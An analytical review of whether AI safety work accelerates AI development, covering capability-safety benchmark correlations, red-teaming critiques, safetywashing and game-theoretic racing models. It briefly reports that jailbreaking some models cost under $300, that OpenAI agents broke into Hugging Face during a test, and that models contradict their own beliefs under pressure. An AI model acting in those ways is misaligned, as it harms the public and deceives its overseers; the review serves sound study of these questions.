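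The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject. Researchers use the Brier score to measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Across the language models, results on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

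These results also complicate earlier advice from Hendrycks and Woodside, who recommended robustness research because it rarely improved general accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that scores on older robustness tests, which use fixed sets of tricky questions or images, now mostly rise with general capability, while scores on tests that use active attacks do not.

A high correlation between models' capability and their scores on a safety test doesn't show that safety research made them more capable. To find that out, someone has to compare the same model with and without a safety method, as OpenAI did when it measured InstructGPT's alignment tax. A low correlation doesn't rule out commercial effects either. Resistance to attack, for example, barely correlates with capability, but a bank might refuse to buy a chatbot that lacks it.

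One reader objected that the correlations may reflect how companies built past models more than they reflect the tests. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, and that alone could make the two scores rise together. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the large negative correlation for biosecurity could become positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations might not last and called them a starting point for deciding which problems bigger models will not solve.

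Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the analysis in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024, which partly answers the objection about past models. Refusal was an exception. Models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones, so this part of safety training seems to make models less useful.

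Tests of honesty can measure different things. TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing the facts, whereas *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise says is true. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents choose dangerous tools, found almost no link between ability and safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews such studies and concludes that some safety properties improve with model size, some get worse and many barely change.

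Small samples can mislead, however. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a strong trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is large enough to make figures near 80% or −80% convincing, but too small to conclude much from the difference between 28% and 33%. Wang, Han and colleagues also found that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would outscore five of 21 real models on one test's main measure.

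### Whom the safeguards protect

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar argue that people expect the wrong thing from RLHF. They say its great success was to stop chatbots from abusing people who had done nothing to provoke it. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but a prompt that merely mentioned Muslims could draw out offensive stereotypes. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days of release because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Now that users usually have to trick a chatbot to get such answers, its developer can fairly disclaim some of the blame.

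The three think RLHF also helps against casual misuse, such as a teenager trying to bully a classmate, because most people use finished products and companies can watch for abuse. They call it "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, since those people can use a model without safeguards.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that some misuse doesn't require tricking the model. A fraudulent email may look like any other because the harm is in the web page it links to, which is never shown to the model. A model could avoid helping with such emails only by refusing to write any emails. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some protections belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.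 The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

The claim about small budgets is now partly out of date. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for less than $300 each. A company can therefore make determined misuse much harder. But an attacker can choose the weakest model, so careful companies protect their own reputations more reliably than they protect the public.

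Companies also apply safeguards unevenly. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that, many times, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" when labs run models for their own use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test rather than serving the public. Labs can have good reasons to leave safeguards off, since they can't measure a model's dangerous abilities if it refuses to show them. But this unevenness is also what one would expect if companies designed safeguards mainly for customers.

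### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Security theatre means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies and officials offer it as the answer to every risk. They studied six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Paid members of the public with little time kept returning to the kinds of failure that were easiest to produce, so harder problems could go untested. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and no standard required them to publish more.

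*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus on technical flaws in the model and neglect the wider system. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products, acknowledged the scepticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), but said that good red-teaming goes beyond benchmarks and imitates real attacks on the whole product. This addresses the complaint about narrowness but not the one about disclosure.

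Narayanan and Kapoor see a conflict of interest. A developer gains from finding a rude answer it can fix, but not from showing that its model is useful for hacking if it cannot prevent that use. They therefore want outsiders to lead the testing and to use it as an early warning. Outsiders need access, which companies can withhold. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports from later that month that neither company would give the institute its new models to test.

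The best recent signs that safety findings can change a release come from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive said he might extend the delay if progress was too slow by January. OpenAI has also halted the roll-out of a model over safety concerns, which prompted the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. These decisions suggest that red-teaming is not only for show, although a company can also discover weaknesses in other ways.

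The six-week delay is longer than the one to four weeks by which Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward. The two are not equivalent, because a company can keep using a model for its own research while it postpones the product. But it does show that safety work sometimes delays a product's release.

### Human feedback and human values

In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argues that RLHF suits companies too well to be a serious way to prevent catastrophe. She calls much alignment work "product development in disguise" and compares RLHF to a marketing focus group. She objects that companies under pressure to sell will choose the values that make a good product, which need not be the ones that prevent a disaster. She doesn't accuse the researchers of bad faith or want them to stop.

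She also doubts that a single model of human preferences can represent people who disagree. For example, if 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reward model described earlier gives A a lead of about 0.4 points, because σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) = 0.6. The lead is the same whether everyone was nearly indifferent or two groups disagreed bitterly. Training then favours A, and the 40% have little influence. This is a poor way to settle a moral dispute, though it may be tolerable for choosing between two summaries.

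Dai also objects that RLHF teaches a chatbot to sound good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both avoided slurs but invented a stereotypically shy, diligent girl called Mei. Wentworth warns more generally that RLHF hides problems. Dai's example supports her claim that polite language can coexist with bias, but it can't show whether RLHF left the bias unchanged, because she had no version of either model without RLHF to compare.

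### Safety as branding

Writers on LessWrong and the EA (effective altruism) Forum adapted the idea of safetywashing from greenwashing. One of the first practices called greenwashing was hotels asking guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. An AI company might safetywash by publicising a safety team that has little power, or by talking about polite chatbots when people are worried about extinction. Critics fear that this misleads people who are deciding where to work, and that a company that already has a reputation for safety has less reason to do the work needed to deserve it.

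One reader of an EA Forum post on safetywashing replied that people can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the right way to make AI safe. The reader worried that people would use the word "safetywashing" against anyone whose approach they disliked, including researchers who work on nearer dangers because they find the arguments about extinction weak. The post's author agreed that this was a risk. The reader also thought that the more specific term the post suggested, "existential safety", would clear up a lot of confusion.

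Scholars concerned with present harms have since directed the accusation back at those who made it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023), a research programme on algorithms and society, described the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park as looking increasingly like "safety washing". It objected to the summit's focus on frontier models and to the prominence of Elon Musk, whose safety record it criticised. Dai calls talk of extinction "critihype", meaning criticism that advertises the power of the thing it criticises. She argues that warnings of an AI takeover encourage people to trust AI with important decisions, and most routes to catastrophe require that trust.

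Hendrycks and Woodside had already answered a similar charge. They conceded that any discussion of extinction might attract attention and investment to AI, but thought this was a poor reason to limit the discussion to a select few. Their answer is reasonable for researchers, but less so for a company that uses its warnings to raise money. The charge of advertising also doesn't fit everyone who gives such warnings, since some groups, such as MIRI, have no AI to sell.

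## Does lower risk lead to wider adoption and harder racing?

Safety work can speed up the AI race by persuading people to adopt AI sooner, which brings in money, or by making companies willing to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Some evidence on adoption comes from what companies and governments do, while most of the evidence on racing comes from economic models.

### Do customers and investors reward safety?

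AI executives say that safety helps sell AI. At the White House in September 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). At the same event, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Both men had good reason to say this whether or not buyers care about safety.

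The United States government's *2025 AI Action Plan* attributes slow adoption in sectors such as health care to distrust of the technology, poor understanding, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Safety researchers can address only some of these causes. Even distrust may have little to do with how a model behaves, since a hospital may worry more about who sees its patients' records and who pays for a mistake.

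Models with weak safeguards have also spread quickly. ChatGPT did, even though users could easily get around its refusals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were released with safeguards that were easy to break. But Meta soon had to withdraw Galactica because it produced biased nonsense. The most likely explanation is that a product must behave well enough to avoid a scandal, and that improving its behavior further matters much less to most buyers. If so, early work on RLHF may have affected adoption far more than today's work on robustness does.

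Investors seem to tolerate a lot of risk. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay whose title uses "P(doom)" for the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that investors who cared about safety would fund more of it and press for stronger rules. It accepts that businesses may prefer safer suppliers because they fear data leaks, but adds that this fear may have little to do with extinction.

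### When a safeguard decides the release date

Safety work affects timing more directly when a company makes safeguards a condition of release. Under a frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities and promises not to deploy one that crosses a set threshold until its safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger. Suppose a model is ready in March and its safeguards in June. Finishing the safeguards a month early would move the release up a month. If the safeguards were going to be ready in February anyway, finishing them sooner would not change the release date.

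Anthropic's 2026 release of its Mythos model looks like one of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), the company first limited access to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and added another 150 organisations in June. Companies also widen access for commercial reasons, so the expansion is weak evidence that better safeguards brought the wider release forward. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is a clearer case, because it may last longer if the safeguards are not ready. Faster safety work could therefore bring the delayed release forward.

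Better safeguards accelerate releases only in a limited sense. A framework that a company follows can delay a release but can't speed it up, and better safeguards shorten that delay. The critics' complaint therefore depends on whether the company would have waited without them. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause suggests that a company facing strong rivals might not have waited long.

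### How governments describe safety

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about whether safety helps or hinders adoption. In 2023 the Biden administration presented the two as complementary. Its *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* combined measures on privacy and discrimination with a call for more responsible deployment in government and consumer industries. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Six months later his administration published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, which described regulation as red tape that held American companies back. But the plan also listed the lack of clear standards as a barrier to adoption, so the two administrations disagreed less about what buyers need than about who should provide it.

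In June 2026 Trump signed an order that revived government review of powerful models before release. A draft had proposed a 90-day review, but PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the final order cut it to 30 days after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the final order. The shorter review meant less delay for the companies, which could then present the order as a source of public trust.

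On 29 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) put their names to a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
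3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense. Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The accord lends some support to MIRI's worry that visible safety work helps companies avoid regulation, because through it the government responded to a series of safety failures with self-policing.

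### Why companies might spend safety on speed

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, but they usually keep most of the protection. Competition could make the effect much stronger in AI. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines how a breakthrough that every company adopts could leave AI as dangerous as before.

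In their model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could become safer without losing performance. But a rival could use the breakthrough to build a more capable system at the old level of risk, and the company may lose the market unless it does the same.

A simplified example, which is an illustration and not their full model, shows how this can cancel the whole benefit. Two labs split a fixed prize in proportion to their performance, *x*. Each causes a disaster with probability *cx*, where *c* measures how dangerous each unit of performance is, and a disaster at either lab leaves both with nothing. The first lab's expected payoff is its share of the prize multiplied by the chance that neither lab causes a disaster:

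*x*<sub>1</sub>/(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − *cx*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *cx*<sub>2</sub>)

A lab keeps raising its performance until the proportional gain in its share equals the proportional loss in its chance of survival. When the labs are level, that happens where 1/(2*x*) = *c*/(1 − *cx*), which gives *cx* = 1/3. Each lab accepts a one-in-three risk whatever the value of *c*. Halving *c* therefore doubles performance and leaves the risk unchanged. The result changes if performance has an upper limit, here 0.8:

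| Danger per unit of performance (*c*) | Performance each lab would choose without a limit | Performance with a limit of 0.8 | Each lab's risk with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 20% |

Safety research does not lower the risk until *c* falls to about 0.42, where the labs reach the limit. After that, every further improvement lowers it. The prize is fixed, so the labs gain nothing as a pair from the extra performance. They would both do better if they agreed to build weaker systems, but each would then be tempted to cheat.

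Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, concludes from the full model that safety research may help most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies already operate at the limit of what they can build. Somewhat careful companies have room to speed up, so only a large breakthrough is sure to make them safer. The group also found cases in which a breakthrough raises total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions it considers unlikely. Making only the leading company safer can reduce risk, and so can safety methods that stop working as systems become more capable.

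The model assumes a fixed limit on performance. A safety method that also makes AI more capable could raise that limit and allow some risk compensation even among reckless companies. RLHF may be such a method, given its negative alignment tax.

Safety work that sells products also gives companies more to spend. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger from AGI depends on the number of firms. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the danger. On these assumptions, Oliver Habryka was right to worry more about the competitors that ChatGPT attracted than about the weeks of development time it saved.

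### Lower danger or faster safety research?

After Amodei called for pacing frontier development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when companies would slow down without a government order. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can each choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capabilities stay within the level that safety research has made safe. Beyond that level, a disaster may happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

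In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two firms that start with equal capability at the edge of safety cannot keep pacing, because either would gain by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down. Between these cutoffs, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. These results apply when the firms base their choices only on their current positions and the current state of safety research.

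Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, safety research advances at half the speed of racing, and the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the safe level. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so with a hazard of 0.9 the firms may race or pace. If a new safeguard cuts the hazard to 0.4, it falls below the lower cutoff and the firms can no longer sustain pacing. If safety research instead speeds up to 0.6 of the speed of racing, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard of 0.9 is then above the upper cutoff, which rules out permanent racing.

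Safety progress can therefore encourage or discourage racing, depending on its kind. A patch that makes it less dangerous to get ahead of safety research encourages companies to race. But companies have more reason to keep pace with safety research when it steadily raises the level of capability they can safely reach, because waiting for it then means giving up less growth. Real techniques may do some of both. The distinction resembles the one between safeguards that postpone a failure and research that removes its cause.

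The model also assumes that firms know the hazard, but in practice they act on the danger they perceive. Training that hides an AI system's faults could therefore encourage racing without making anyone safer, while red-teaming that uncovers a serious danger could encourage restraint. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce this problem. However, they treat the speed of safety research as fixed, so their model cannot show what happens when racing companies take money or staff away from safety research.

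### How much of the gain does racing take back?

Gan (2026) tries to quantify these effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and the period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the duration and the probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative.

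A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount on later profits, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, the first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and competition for the prize adds 7.5%, for a total of 8.25%. If one rule set the same speed for everyone, no lab could get ahead, and labs as a group would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

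Gan then requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which is all they have left, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. In a separate calculation, he makes safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so most of the benefit remains, unlike in the example of the two labs.

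A common speed rule reduces the risk far more. The rule that best serves the three labs almost stops capability research, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 6%. Even a rule that could add no more than a year would lower it to 47%, further than the fivefold increase in safety spending does. If only one lab nearly stops capability research, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what binding all three labs achieves. Gan concludes that the White House accord could lower risk by improving safety but would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would not change that.

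The exact figures are not very reliable. Gan set the strength of competition to make racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the model cannot show that competition explains such a high share. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so it does not account for the possibility that safer products bring in money for more research. Racing could therefore offset more than a third of the gain.

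### What people did when the risk fell

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested risk compensation in people. Participants recruited online were paired as companies in a technology race, and 338 of them were included in the analysis. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved their company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and usually earned more immediately. After at least five rounds, the player in front won a prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

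The main comparison, planned in advance, found no difference. Players chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. This suggests some risk compensation, but the effect was small. A typical winner would have faced a loss about 33% of the time under the 60% maximum and about 6% under the 10% maximum. The additional unsafe choices offset less than one percentage point of that improvement. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

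Players paid more attention to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high when the rival had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but this depended on what both players had done in the previous round and on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. The players were risking a few pounds of their own, and a winner's loss did not hurt the rival, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a competitor than about how a company would react to a safer technology.

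### When only careful labs adopt the safeguards

All the arguments for risk compensation assume that companies adopt the new safety methods. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* starts from the opposite worry, that only some of them will. It rests on four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI also improve it faster.
2. Cautious labs develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
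3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy for regulation, cautious labs will adopt more of the new safety standards than reckless labs will.

Each costly new safeguard then slows the cautious labs a little more. Investors move to the labs that are ahead, those labs use their better models to improve faster, and eventually the most reckless lab leads. The essay concludes that safety researchers need governments to impose their methods on everyone, and it calls for more funding for lobbying and policy work.

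The second premise is the weakest, as the essay admits. Some safety methods require few resources or improve the product, and reckless labs have a commercial reason to adopt those, as they did with RLHF. A method that does both may speed up every lab. The argument applies much better to lengthy testing and to delays such as Anthropic's six weeks, which may slow only the labs that people would most like to see in front. It therefore concerns different safety work from the kind Michael Nielsen criticises.

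Gan found that when a single lab held back, its rivals slowed down somewhat, which suggests that voluntary caution can still reduce risk. But he assumes that all labs are equally dangerous at the same speed, which leaves out the essay's main concern. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, simulated developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that subsidizing safety-conscious developers to help them keep up does not reliably improve safety unless those developers care much more about it than their competitors do.
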